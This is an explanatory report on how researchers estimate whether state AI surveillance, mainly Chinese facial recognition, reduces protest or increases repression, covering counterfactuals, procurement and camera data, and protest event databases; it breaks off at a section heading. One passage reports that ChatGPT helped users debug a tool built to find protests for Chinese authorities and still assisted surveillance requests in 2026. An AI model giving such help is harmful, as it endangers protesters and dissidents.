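# Measuring the causal effects of AI deployments on political repression and protest

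## What it means to say that AI surveillance causes repression or prevents protest

AI surveillance is the use of machine-learning software by police and other state bodies to watch people. The software recognises faces in camera footage, scans social media posts or tries to predict where crime will happen. Vendors often bundle these functions into city-wide command centres marketed as "safe city" platforms. Governments of every type have bought such systems over roughly the past fifteen years. Many people who write about these purchases claim that the systems make governments more repressive or keep citizens from protesting, and researchers have only recently begun to test these causal claims.

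Most of the familiar figures on AI surveillance are counts of where it is used. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, searched news reports, company documents and academic work country by country. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2019) found the technology in use in at least 75 of 176 countries, and an update, *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2022), raised the number to 97, of which 52 were democracies. These counts show that a tool is present, but showing that it reduces protest requires comparing the world as it is with one in which the government never had the tool. Feldstein was careful not to tie the recorded cases to harmful outcomes.

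Counts of adopters do not measure the effects of AI surveillance. In the 2019 index, 51 percent of advanced democracies had AI surveillance, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. Rich countries can afford the systems and are more often democracies, so this difference does not show that facial recognition makes a country free.

Documented use is better evidence than a count, but it does not establish an effect. Feldstein reports that Indian authorities have used facial recognition to track down protesters. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces in detail how six AI systems, from American licence-plate readers to a police platform in China, were built and used. By design, it does not compare the systems by impact. Such work shows how a tool can serve repression, but not whether the police would have found the same protesters anyway, through informers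 or phone records.

Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, asked whether these systems work and wrote that rigorous evidence from outside China was "thin to nonexistent". *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the main study of Chinese procurement records, cited Greitens for the point that the effect of surveillance AI on repression was still an open question. Its own results cover only China and mostly concern protest.

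### What facial recognition does for police

Most of the causal research concerns facial recognition, which police use in two ways. One is to identify people. The software converts a face recorded by a camera into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists computed from photographs on file, and reports a match if the resemblance passes a set threshold. Beraja and colleagues describe a 2018 contract in which a municipal police department in Heilongjiang, a province in north-eastern China, ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. Police can use the same procedure to identify people at a demonstration. The German Marshall Fund's *On Facial Recognition, the U.S. Isn't China—Yet* describes how software in Hong Kong picked individuals out of protest footage and checked them against databases, and how demonstrators cut down lamp posts that they suspected of hiding cameras.

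The other use is to find a known person again. Once police have the numbers for a face, they can search for it across many cameras, retrace the person's route or receive an alert when the person walks past. In 2017 the authorities in Guizhou, in south-west China, let a BBC journalist try to evade the local camera network. According to the news site Worldcrunch, the system flagged his face and police intercepted him in under seven minutes. Because this was an officially approved demonstration, it is stronger evidence of what the network could do when police were prepared than of how it worked in ordinary policing.

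Facial recognition can also match the wrong person. *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* (Ojo) reports that police at a St Petersburg railway station detained the singer of a Russian rock band because a system had mistaken him for a Ukrainian journalist. Such errors make the system worse at catching the right person, but they may do little to make people less afraid of it.

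Facial recognition could reduce protest in two ways. People may stay at home because they believe cameras will identify them (deterrence), or police may identify organisers and stop them before a protest forms (interception). *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper on China, attributes deterrence mainly to visible cameras and interception mainly to recognition software. Deterrence can work even if the software performs badly, as long as people think it performs well, but interception needs accurate matches and officers to act on them. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), the Population Studies and Training Center's summary of work by the researcher Han Zhang, reports that information alone does not prevent protest and that authoritarian governments have relied on local police and neighbourhood "grid workers" to use it.

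### The counterfactual

Researchers can test a causal claim only after defining its unit, treatment, outcome and counterfactual. The unit is what they compare, usually a place in a period, such as one city in one year. In the Chinese procurement study, it is a prefecture, the administrative level below the province, in one quarter. The treatment is the possible cause being studied, here a deployment, meaning an AI system in actual use by a state body. The outcome is what the treatment may change, here the amount of protest or repression. The counterfactual is what would have happened in the same place and period without the deployment, and the effect is the difference between the actual outcome and the counterfactual.

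Suppose City A buys a facial recognition system, uses it, and has 12 protests in a year, while City B does not buy one and has 4. Suppose also that City A would have had 15 protests without the system. The system then prevented three protests in City A, even though City A had more protests than City B.

| | Protests with the system | Protests without the system |
|---|---|---|
| City A (buys) | 12 | 15 (nobody sees this) |
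| City B (does not buy) | (nobody sees this) | 4 |

The naive comparison sets 12 against 4 and gives +8, as if the system had caused eight protests. The true effect in City A is 12 − 15 = −3, a fall of one fifth. The rest of the gap, 15 − 4 = 11, is the amount by which City A was more prone to protest to begin with:

12 − 4 = (12 − 15) + (15 − 4)

8 = −3 + 11

The 11 is selection bias. Places that deploy AI surveillance differ from places that do not, and their outcomes would have differed even if nobody had deployed it. Here the bias is large enough to make a reduction look like an increase.

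Comparing protest counts in cities with and without AI surveillance can overstate the technology's effect as well as understate it. Suppose a prosperous city buys a system mainly to manage traffic and has 2 protests, as it would have had anyway, while a poorer city that cannot afford one has 6. The comparison suggests that the system prevented four protests, but its true effect is zero. Because the bias can run in either direction, a researcher cannot assume that the raw difference is a cautious estimate.

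With many cities, the usual target is the average effect on the treated, which is the mean of these differences across the places that deployed. If a City C also bought the system and had 9 protests where it would have had 10, its effect is −1, and the average for A and C is −2. In general notation, let Y₁ be a place's outcome with the deployment and Y₀ its outcome without. Then

naive difference = mean of (Y₁ − Y₀) among deployers + (mean Y₀ among deployers − mean Y₀ among non-deployers).

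The first term on the right is the average effect on the treated, and the second is selection. Both contain the mean of Y₀ among deployers, which nobody observes, and every research design in this field is a way to estimate it. Difference-in-differences, for example, estimates it using the trend in places that did not deploy. The average effect on the treated covers only places that deployed, so it does not measure what the system would do in City B, which has few protests to prevent.

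Governments often choose where to deploy surveillance systems for reasons connected with protest. If they assigned the systems at random, selection bias would average out to zero over enough cities. Beraja and colleagues explain that they avoid simply comparing prefectures' AI purchases with their later unrest because police buy the software where unrest is likely.

Selection usually arises through confounders, which influence both the deployment and the outcome. Crime is a plausible confounder. Greitens found that countries with high crime rates are more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance platforms, and such countries may also police more harshly and arrest more people regardless of their equipment. A government's general desire for control is another, and it is harder to measure. In *The Sentinel State*, the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that authoritarian control in China owes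 less to facial recognition than to human informers and state workers, as Cheung (2024) reports in the *China Books Review*. If the officials who buy the most software also recruit the most informers, comparing cities by their software will wrongly attribute the informers' effect to the software.

Comparing a place with its own past does not solve the problem either. Feldstein notes that the government installed 8,000 cameras in the Pakistani city of Lahore in 2016, and that total crime in the surrounding province, Punjab, then rose or stayed flat for several years. This is weak evidence for his suggestion that the technology has yet to deliver in many countries, because crime might have risen faster without the cameras. The crime figure also covers the whole province, not just the city where the cameras were installed.

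"Without the deployment" can mean more than one thing, because a police force that does not buy software may spend the money on officers instead. Beraja and colleagues find that Chinese public security agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. An estimate of the effect of deployment there therefore includes the effects of both the software and the smaller force, and an estimate that holds the number of officers fixed would measure a different effect. Buyers also do not always deploy what they buy. Feldstein mentions a smart city project in Kenya that had barely started after thirteen years. Researchers mostly see contracts, so they often study the effect of buying and have to argue that use followed.

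### Four claims that often travel together

People who say that AI surveillance entrenches autocrats may mean any of four things, and people regularly treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

**Unrest leads governments to buy surveillance AI.** Beraja and colleagues find that public security agencies in China buy substantially more facial recognition in the quarter right after local unrest, with only small increases just before it. A companion study of the world market, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, a pattern absent among mature democracies. Egypt also fits this pattern. It has put 6,000 facial recognition cameras in its new capital, and CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, reports the view that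 the government wants to prevent a repeat of the 2011 protests that brought down Hosni Mubarak. All of this evidence concerns what governments want from the technology, which may not do what they hoped.

**Buying reduces protest.** Testing this claim requires an estimate of how much protest there would have been without the purchase. That is hard to find if the first claim is true and unrest drives purchases, because the buyers are then the restless places, as City A was. *AI-tocracy* is the main attempt to solve this problem. It finds that weather conducive to unrest produces less of it in prefectures that have already accumulated more police AI. Public accounts tend to report this result less precisely. For example, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) says the research suggests that fewer people protest when public safety agencies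 acquire the technology. The study measured the number of events in news reports, including demands and threats as well as protests, not the number of people who took part.

The claim that buying AI surveillance increases repression can be tested only if repression is measured by something other than the surveillance itself, such as arrests, prosecutions or bans on assembly. Ritter and Conrad, in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, define repression as any actual or threatened limit or coercive act by which the authorities try to control or prevent challenges to the existing distribution of power or policy, and their examples include unlawful surveillance. Under that definition, a government that buys a system to watch its opponents becomes more repressive by using it, whatever the data show. Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, study both kinds of outcome.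 They ask whether Chinese technology transfers help governments expand digital surveillance, which is close to asking whether the equipment is switched on, and whether the transfers help governments target people for what they post online, which requires a further decision by an official.

**Buying helps a regime survive.** This is the largest claim and the one furthest from the data. It depends on the second claim, or something like it, and on the assumption that less protest makes a regime safer. That assumption is open to doubt. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019) starts from the observation that rulers sometimes allow protests that their security forces could prevent. Local protests can also show a central government where its officials are failing, so a ruler who silences them may lose useful information. *China's Paper Tiger Surveillance State* (2021), an opinion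 article in The Diplomat, raises the question of whether relying on surveillance might weaken the Communist Party's hold on power. Beraja and colleagues write in *AI-tocracy* that AI strengthens the Chinese regime, but they add in a footnote that they do not think China's stability rests primarily on AI.

Their export study shows how easily one claim can be mistaken for another. It reports no sign that imports were already rising before unrest, which supports a causal reading of the first claim. It then reports that imports of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest "coincide with" declining institutions, and suggests that China may be exporting its surveillance state. This second finding establishes only a correlation. A leader who has decided to consolidate power may buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year, but would have weakened the courts even without the cameras. Greitens,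 in *Assessing the Global Impact of Chinese Surveillance Technology*, is more cautious and lists public safety, human rights violations and democratic backsliding as separate outcomes.

### The quiet city

The hardest case is a city with no protests and no arrests, because its residents may be content or so thoroughly controlled that nobody tries anything. Suppose there is one city of each kind and both use facial recognition. Without it, the contented city would still have had 0 protests that year, so the system has no effect there, while the controlled city would have had 15, so the effect is −15. The two cities have the same records of protests and arrests for the year.

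Ritter and Conrad describe two ways that repression can keep a city quiet. Authorities may use curfews, surveillance or the early arrest of leaders to obstruct a movement before it appears in public, which is preventive repression. Or people may stay home because they expect harsh treatment, in which case an observer sees neither protest nor repression, even though the threat of repression prevented the protest.

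The second and third claims can then conflict. Suppose that without the system a city would have had 15 marches and 40 arrests at them. With it, police identify six organisers and visit them at home, and no march takes place. Buying the system has reduced protest and, measured by arrests, has also reduced repression from 40 to 0, yet most people would say that the city had become less free. An MIT economist quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists expects this pattern, in which autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because they can chill unrest in advance. A study that counted only arrests or beatings would record the change as an improvement.

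Foreign governments may punish visible violence more than quiet prevention. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two episodes in Zimbabwe. In March 2011 the authorities deployed riot police and arrested organisers ahead of an opposition march, which never took place, and the United States expressed concern. In August 2018 soldiers fired on crowds after a disputed election, and the United States imposed new sanctions. If this pattern holds more widely, rulers have a reason to prefer prevention, and software that identifies organisers early makes prevention easier.

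Andirin and colleagues also propose a way to tell the two kinds of quiet apart. A regime that blocks every protest it foresees leaves only the ones it did not, so protests in a heavily preventive country should tend to come without warning. This method needs some protests to study, so in a city that has none, a researcher has to look for other evidence, such as permits that officials refused or organisers whom police questioned.

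## Measuring deployment: adopter counts, contracts and cameras

To estimate the effects of AI surveillance, researchers need to know which places deployed it, when and on what scale. Governments seldom volunteer this information. Eduardo Ferreyra of the Argentine group Asociación por los Derechos Civiles, whom Feldstein cites, notes that governments avoid publishing contract details for newly bought surveillance technology. Researchers therefore look for evidence of purchases in news reports, company publicity and procurement databases.

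### Counting countries

The simplest measure is whether a country uses AI surveillance. For the 2019 Carnegie index, Feldstein took his list of countries from Varieties of Democracy, an academic project that rates political regimes, and looked for evidence that each government used at least one of three kinds of system. He found such evidence for 75 countries, of which 64 had facial recognition, 56 had smart-city or safe-city platforms and 52 had "smart policing" software, which analyses data to guide police work. He ranked large newspapers and news magazines as the most reliable sources, followed by major national media, then web articles and blog posts. He accepted the weakest sources only when others corroborated them.

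Feldstein's index codes adoption as yes or no, so a country with one pilot project counts the same as China. He chose this coding because he had so little information about how governments used the systems that any intensity score would have reflected his own judgement. The index also lacks adoption dates. Most of its sources come from 2017 to 2019, and Feldstein thought it nearly impossible to establish which systems were running in which year. Without dates, researchers cannot use the index to compare a country before and after it adopted the technology.

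He also disclosed that one full-time researcher and some volunteers did the work. In eight countries, including Angola, Belarus and Hungary, he found hints of AI surveillance but too little proof to add them to the index. Anyone who uses the index to divide countries into adopters and non-adopters will therefore count these eight as non-adopters.

Adopter counts can also rise because researchers search more thoroughly. The *Freedom on the Net 2018* report found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 18 of 65 countries. About a year later, Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65, and he presents the difference as evidence of rapid spread. Some of the increase was probably real, but different researchers made the two counts, and the second search may have been more thorough.

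The trade publication IPVM, which covers the video surveillance industry, checked the index and found errors in both directions. IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* pointed to sources from 2009 that described network cameras without AI in China and South Korea. It also objected that the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision sold AI cameras in virtually every country, so the count of 75 was far too low. Feldstein accepted the first criticism and removed the sources. He replied to the second that he wanted to record government use at scale, and that a few standalone cameras in a police department reveal little. His reply is reasonable, since the sale of AI cameras in a country doesn't show that its government uses them, but a yes-or-no index cannot show which governments use the systems at scale.

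*AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) was last updated in March 2022 and covers 179 countries. It adds social media surveillance as a category, so the rise from 75 adopters to 97 partly reflects a wider definition. It leaves out airport border gates and private uses such as cameras in shopping malls. Feldstein describes the 97 governments both as having "acquired" the technology and as "actively using" it, although a government can acquire it without using it. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* page still presents the 2019 version, so readers may quote old figures as current.

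### Counting contracts in China

Procurement records, unlike the index, identify the buyer, the date and the place within the country. Beraja and colleagues built their measure from these records in four steps.

One dataset starts from 2,997,105 contracts that Chinese governments at all levels signed between 2013 and 2019, listed in a Ministry of Finance database. Each record gives the good or service, the date, the value and the winning bid.

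Next they drew up a list of 7,837 companies that make facial recognition software. They found most of them in Tianyancha, a commercial database of Chinese firms, and checked the classification by hand against company descriptions and product lists. Some, such as Yitu, specialise in facial recognition. Others, such as Hikvision, are hardware makers with large software operations, and a few are AI units inside conglomerates such as Baidu.

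They then matched the two lists and sorted the matches by buyer. A contract counted as public security if the buyer was a police department, a border or national security unit, an office for "stability maintenance" or a city's digital management unit, or if the contract belonged to a national surveillance programme such as Skynet. This gave 28,023 public-security contracts, less than 1 percent of the original database. The remaining 6,557 matches came from other public bodies, such as state banks, hospitals and schools. Only 1,095 of the 7,837 firms had won any public-security contracts, and these firms averaged about 26 each.

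Finally, they assigned each contract to the prefecture that signed it and added the contracts up over time. If cₚₛ is the number of public-security contracts that prefecture p signed in quarter s, its stock of AI at the end of quarter t is

Sₚₜ = cₚ₁ + cₚ₂ + … + cₚₜ

A prefecture that signed two contracts in its first quarter, none in its second and three in its third has a stock of 5. The stock never falls, so a system that the police have abandoned still counts. Each contract adds 1 whatever its size, so the Heilongjiang system for 30 million people counts the same as the smallest order.

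#### Contracts that are not for facial recognition

This procedure identifies AI contracts by their seller and buyer, regardless of what was bought. According to Feldstein, Hikvision and its competitor Dahua make nearly 40 percent of the world's surveillance cameras, so many police forces presumably buy plain cameras, recorders or spare parts from them. If a police department in the Chinese data orders replacement cameras from Hikvision, the order counts as AI procurement.

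Nobody has published a figure for how often contracts with AI firms are for something other than AI. Beraja and colleagues describe checking the firms by hand, but not the contracts. They called the 28,023 contracts procurement "on AI technology" in their 2022 working paper and, more accurately, contracts "issued to AI firms" in the published article. Each record states what the agency bought, so a researcher could estimate the share by reading a sample. Three hundred randomly chosen Hikvision contracts would be enough to estimate that firm's share to within about six percentage points.

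The buyer's identity also does not always show what a contract is for. A city's digital management unit may want software for traffic or street cleaning, but its contract still counts as public security. The procedure can miss deployments as well. If a telecoms company wins a contract for a city-wide camera network and buys the recognition software from a subcontractor, the contract is not counted because the winning firm is not on the list.

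If these errors fall at random across prefectures, they make heavy and light buyers harder to tell apart and usually make an effect look smaller than it is. If the prefectures recorded as having a large stock of AI are really those that bought many cameras, a researcher may attribute the cameras' effect to the software.

#### Provincial purchases

Beraja and colleagues exclude contracts signed by the central government or a province from their main analysis, because they need to assign each purchase to a prefecture and a provincial contract does not show which prefectures the system serves. The resulting undercount is largest where surveillance is heaviest. In Xinjiang, where the state has combined biometric and online monitoring of the Uyghur population, the provincial government issued almost 40 percent of the public-security AI contracts, so a prefecture there may have far more facial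 recognition than its own contracts suggest. Comparing each prefecture with its own past corrects for the undercount if it stays constant, but not if it grows as the province buys more systems.

#### Two counts that do not agree

The article's text and summary table are also inconsistent. The text reports more than four times as many public-security contracts as other contracts, but the table gives means of 1.691 public-security contracts and 2.285 others across 8,167 prefecture-quarters (one prefecture in one quarter). Those means imply totals of about 13,800 and 18,700.

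| | Contracts according to the text | Contracts implied by the table |
|---|---|---|
| Public security | 28,023 | about 13,800 |
| Other public bodies | 6,557 | about 18,700 |
| Total | 34,580 | about 32,500 |

The totals are close, but the split between public-security and other contracts differs. Dropping provincial and central contracts could explain why the public-security figure falls by half, but not why the figure for other contracts nearly triples, because leaving contracts out cannot raise a count. Swapped rows would not explain the difference either, since correcting them would still leave 13,800 other contracts where the text has 6,557. The table may use a broader definition of "other", but Beraja and colleagues do not describe one. The working paper prints the same numbers, and its appendix shows the split only as a chart, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

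It may be only a mistake in a printed table, in which case the estimates are unaffected. But the split matters to the article's argument because Beraja and colleagues use the contracts of banks, hospitals and schools for a placebo test, a repeat of the analysis where no effect should appear. That test depends on having the right contracts in each group.

### Counting cameras and money

Cameras are easier to count than software. Beraja and colleagues identified 17,306 public-security contracts for surveillance cameras and estimated how many cameras each prefecture bought. From 2013 to 2019 the average was 60,437 and the median 20,439, because a small number of prefectures bought far more than the rest. Where a contract does not state the number of cameras, the researchers estimated it from the contract's value, which would produce too high a number if the contract also paid for poles, cabling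 and storage.

Spending is another possible measure. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) cites an investigation by the magazine ChinaFile, which found that central and local governments in China spent $2.1 billion on surveillance cameras between 2016 and 2020. This seems inconsistent with the camera counts. An average of 60,437 cameras across 344 prefectures makes almost 21 million, so governments would have spent only about $100 on each. The spending and camera figures cover only partly overlapping periods, but the mismatch suggests that ChinaFile missed a lot of spending, that the camera estimates are too high, or both.

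Neither measure shows whether anyone connected the cameras to recognition software. Researchers have also counted cameras in street-view photographs, which at least show equipment that has been installed, not only ordered.

### Contract, installation, use and accuracy

A contract is a promise to deliver equipment. Deployment, in the sense that matters for protest, also requires the supplier to install the system and officers to use it, and either step can fail. Interception further requires the system to identify the right people, which it may not do.

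Some projects never get from contract to installation. Feldstein reports that the stalled Kenyan smart city had run into legal and logistical trouble, and that during the COVID-19 pandemic many states bought or built contact-tracing apps, temperature sensors and similar tools but failed to put them fully into operation.

Installed equipment may still be of little use to police. People in the Philippines told Feldstein that the Chinese systems their government had bought were mostly "security theater", there to frighten people without making anyone much safer. He suggests that such systems disappoint because there are too few trained staff or because the systems cannot exchange data. These cameras might still deter people from marching, but they would not help police find the organisers.

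Systems in regular use can still be inaccurate. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain 2026) cites research that found high rates of false matches when British police used facial recognition on live camera footage. It also cites the case of a Black man in the United States whom police arrested after a wrong match.

A study of contracts therefore estimates the effect of buying a system, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it. Suppose ten prefectures buy a system, six of them run it, and running it prevents five protests a year in each of those six. The average effect among the ten buyers is then (6 × 5) / 10 = 3 protests prevented a year. A government deciding whether to buy would want to know this average, because its own project may fail too, while someone who lives in a city where the police run the system would want to know the effect of using it, which is 5.

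Beraja and colleagues offer some evidence that Chinese police used the facial recognition AI they bought. For each extra standard deviation of it, the share of the next year's recruits hired for desk jobs rose by nearly five percentage points. Police departments would have no reason to reorganise around the purchases if they were for show. Total hiring also fell, but the evidence for this is statistically weaker. The police may have needed more desk staff to operate the software. Their leaders may also have been modernising everything at once, in which case the new desk staff may have had nothing to do with facial recognition.

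Conversely, some systems come into use that purchase records would not reveal. According to Feldstein, the Chinese company Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a surveillance system as a showcase in 2017. A gift may involve no tender. He also recounts that police in Baltimore secretly filmed the whole city from the air, which the public learned from journalists in 2016.

### Official disclosure, and whether China's records are still open

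Some governments publish lists of the AI they use. A 2020 executive order requires American federal agencies to publish an annual inventory of the AI they use outside classified work, and the combined inventory for 2024 has more than 2,000 entries. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes that independent audits of these inventories found substantial under-reporting and inconsistent categories. The exemption for classified work also removes much of the surveillance that a study of repression would look for. City purchases are even harder to track. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), which draws on interviews with 19 local government employees, notes that important information about how governments buy AI is not always public.

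The Chinese contract data end in 2019, and anyone extending them has to consider whether police still publish as much as they did, a question with no good answer yet. Some sensitive notices were still readable in late 2025. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* refers to a collection by Cheung and Lau (2025) of procurement records from the second half of that year in which the Chinese military sought tools built on models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. But notices can remain online in one part of the state and disappear in another, so the military records do not show what local police departments post.

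A drop in the number of published contracts after 2019 could mean that police bought less or that they published less. The problem is worst if officials hide purchases more often in restless prefectures, which would then appear to have little AI just when they were buying it. Researchers could check for this by counting other police purchases, such as vehicles and uniforms, in the same database. If these continued at the old rate while surveillance contracts vanished, concealment would be a more likely explanation, although police might also have already bought all the surveillance equipment they needed.

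### Language models that leave no contract

All of these measures rest on the assumption that surveillance AI is a product sold to the police. That assumption is weaker for general-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can read, sort and summarise large amounts of text and write computer code, which is useful for following what people say about a planned protest. An official or their contractor can use them through an ordinary account, without any tender that mentions surveillance.

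In at least one documented case, in February 2025, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that it traced to China. According to Hussain, the users had asked ChatGPT to help correct the code of a social media monitoring tool designed to find human rights demonstrations and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. They had also used ChatGPT to draft sales material, which described reports going to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who followed protests abroad. Sales material is often exaggerated, so it is weak evidence that any agency received such reports. The case does show that people were building surveillance software with a general-purpose product, which OpenAI discovered only because it could see how the accounts behaved. When Hussain tested the public version of ChatGPT in spring 2026, it still gave substantive help with many surveillance-related requests.

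When an agency pays a contractor to build a system around a language model, the order can appear in procurement records, as with the military tenders for DeepSeek-based tools, but those records do not show a police officer pasting posts into a chatbot. This gap does not affect Beraja and colleagues, whose contract data predate the wide availability of such models. In studies of later years, some of the places counted as having no AI surveillance will have it. If AI does reduce protest, protest will be lower in those comparison places too, and the estimated effect will be too small.

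Researchers have begun to look for AI use directly instead of relying on purchases. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* looks for signs of machine-written text in public government documents, which can reveal offices that routinely use language models, whether or not they have bought one. The method does not detect police who use a model to read other people's messages, because this produces no public document. If the police run a downloadable model on their own computers, no company has a record of it either.

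## Measuring protest and repression

Nobody keeps a complete record of protests in a country like China, so most studies count the protests that somebody reported. Repression is harder to count because officials often hide it and its most effective forms stop protests before they start, leaving no protest to report.

### From news report to coded event

Beraja and colleagues take their protest data from GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, which turns news articles from around the world into a list of events. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016, *Science*) explain that software for such databases splits each article into sentences, finds the subject, verb and object of each, and matches the verb to a category in a standard scheme called CAMEO. For example, a sentence in which the American secretary of state complains about Russia's support for Syria's president is recorded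 as the US government disapproving of the Russian government. Other software adds a date and a place.

Errors can enter at every step. The software may mistake the meaning of a word. In a Northeastern University news article by Thea Singer, David Lazer, a co-author of the *Science* article, gave the example of a candidate "protesting" a rival's comments, which the software can record as a protest. Because the software handles sentences one at a time, it often mistakes an old event mentioned as background for a new one. It can also put an event in the wrong place. Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, found many protests in Hong Kong listed under the United Kingdom.

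One march can also become several events if newspapers describe it differently. Beraja and colleagues write that GDELT records a single event when several sources cover the same one, but Wang and colleagues write that GDELT was never designed to remove duplicates. If Wang and colleagues are right, GDELT counts large protests several times because they attract the most articles.

Beraja and colleagues count 9,267 events of political unrest in China from 2014 to 2020. They start in 2014 because GDELT greatly expanded its sources that year. Their events fall into three CAMEO categories, and their summary table gives the average for one prefecture in one quarter:

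| Category | Events per prefecture-quarter | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Protests | 0.607 | 25% |
| Demands | 0.720 | 30% |
| Threats | 1.092 | 45% |
| All unrest | 2.419 | 100% |

Three quarters of the "unrest" in the main Chinese study consists of demands and threats rather than protests. Demands include calls for material aid or a change of policy, and threats include threats to boycott. A government may well care about these, but measured unrest can fall without any change in protest. If threats halved and everything else stayed the same, measured unrest would fall by 23 percent.

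The events are also very unevenly spread. The standard deviation is 18.5, more than seven times the mean of 2.419, so a few prefectures in a few quarters account for much of the total. Across 8,167 prefecture-quarters, that mean implies about 19,800 events, more than twice the 9,267 reported in the text, and the passage that introduces the data does not explain the difference.

### Checking the events against the articles

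GDELT stores a link to the news article behind most of its events, so researchers can check whether the article describes a protest. Wang and colleagues started with 344,481 protest records that had a working link. They used software to remove duplicates and records that were unlikely to concern a protest at the time, which left 113,932. Of those, 49.5 percent referred to actual protests. They concluded that 21 percent of the valid links led to a true protest event. In ICEWS, another automated database, about 80 percent of the records that passed a keyword filter referred to actual protests.

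Hoffmann and colleagues also compared databases with one another. In Latin America, the correlation between GDELT's protest counts and those of a hand-coded database was 0.222, on a scale where 1 means that two series rise and fall together and 0 means that they are unrelated. GDELT and ICEWS, which are both meant to cover the whole world, correlated at only 0.317. Agreement improved during large waves of protest, and when the researchers counted by week or month instead of by day. The improvement over longer periods helps Beraja and colleagues, who count by quarter. Hoffmann and colleagues also cite two higher correlations, 0.80 against a hand-coded database built from the *New York Times* and 0.84 against ICEWS for Egypt in 2011 and 2012. Agreement therefore seems good where the press covers protest heavily and poor elsewhere.

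Hoffmann and colleagues searched GDELT for protests in Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom from 2015 to 2020 and found 379,747 events. Four coders read the articles for a random sample of 1,000 and could confirm 448. The team then trained a machine-learning classifier to identify the false events from GDELT's other data about each event, but it failed. They inferred that the errors are not systematic, so comparisons between places and periods may be reliable even though the counts are wrong.

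That inference is weaker than it looks, though it would justify much of the research that uses GDELT. A program trained on at most 1,000 cases can easily miss a pattern, and six European countries with a free press are a poor guide to China. The team later gave the program the text of the articles and kept only events that at least eleven articles had mentioned. Even then, human coders confirmed only 3,564 of the 6,190 events it marked as protests, so more than four in ten were false.

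*Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* (2026) tests a different part of GDELT, its lists of the people, organisations and places in each article. It compares GDELT's own lists with lists that researchers rebuilt for about 192,000 articles. The two sets scored 0.66 on locations, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This suggests that place names are a weak point, though it does not show which set was wrong. The comparison also found a gap in GDELT's published files from 14 June to 1 July 2025, which GDELT has not explained. A researcher who counted events in those months without knowing about the gap would see a false drop in unrest.

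Human coders make fewer such mistakes. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) employs about 200 specialists who know the regions and languages they cover. According to *LEMONADE* (2025), a check of 1,265 randomly chosen ACLED events found 5 coded as the wrong type and 12 coded in the wrong place. The check didn't measure how many events the coders missed. Human coding also doesn't settle which events to count. ACLED's founders and their critics still disagree about why hand-coded databases differ, and *Measurement issues in conflict event data* (2025) gives the critics' explanation.

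#### What false events do to an estimate

False events make the effect of surveillance look smaller when their number doesn't depend on surveillance. Suppose a city has 100 recorded events, of which 45 are real, about the share in the European sample. If a new surveillance system prevents a fifth of the real events, they fall from 45 to 36 while the 55 false ones remain, so the total falls from 100 to 91. The measured fall is 9 percent instead of the true 20 percent. A study that finds an effect despite this kind of error has probably underestimated it.

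GDELT also misses many protests. Andirin and colleagues compared it with a scholar's list of 621 protests in China from 2010 to 2012. GDELT had 15 protests with a usable location for the same period, and none matched any on the list, even the 34 with more than 5,000 participants. Those years precede GDELT's expansion, so the result does not describe the data that Beraja and colleagues used. A later comparison, for two waves of protest in Iran in 2017–2018 and 2019, may be a better guide. GDELT captured 76 percent of the protests in large cities other than the capital but only 15 percent of those in smaller places. If its coverage of China is similar, it captures protests in Wuhan much more completely than those in a rural prefecture.

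### Other records of protest in China

The largest alternative comes from social media. Han Zhang and Jennifer Pan (2019), in *CASM*, trained software to use text and pictures to recognise posts about offline protests on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. They identified more than 100,000 events from 2010 to 2017. GDELT's total for a period of similar length is 9,267, of which only about 2,300 would be protests if the shares in the table above apply.

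On Weibo, too, news organisations' accounts missed most protests, covering 6.3 percent of those in the Zhang and Pan data. Government accounts covered 0.4 percent. The news accounts also tended to avoid protests aimed at the government. GDELT relies on news, so it probably draws on a small and selective share of protests. Social media data have gaps as well. Zhang and Pan found relatively few events connected with ethnic or religious conflict, so their data would be a poor basis for studying Xinjiang.

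Göbel's *The political logic of protest repression in China* uses another collection of more than 70,000 protests from social media. Two Chinese citizens, Lu Yuyu and Li Tingyu, gathered the records by searching Weibo every day and published what they found. Police detained them in June 2016, and the collection stopped. Recorded protests fall to zero that month in their data because the state had repressed the people counting them.

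Two other sources have narrower coverage. The China Dissent Monitor, run by the American organisation Freedom House, combines news, social media and reports from civil society groups, and includes small and less public acts of dissent that other sources omit. But it began only in 2022, and the procurement records described above end in 2019, so the two cannot be joined. China Labour Bulletin, a labour rights organisation in Hong Kong that closed in 2025, kept a strike map that overlaps with the procurement years. The map recorded strikes and other protests by workers, so it is useful for checking labour unrest but omits disputes over land, housing or pollution.

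### When reporting changes along with surveillance

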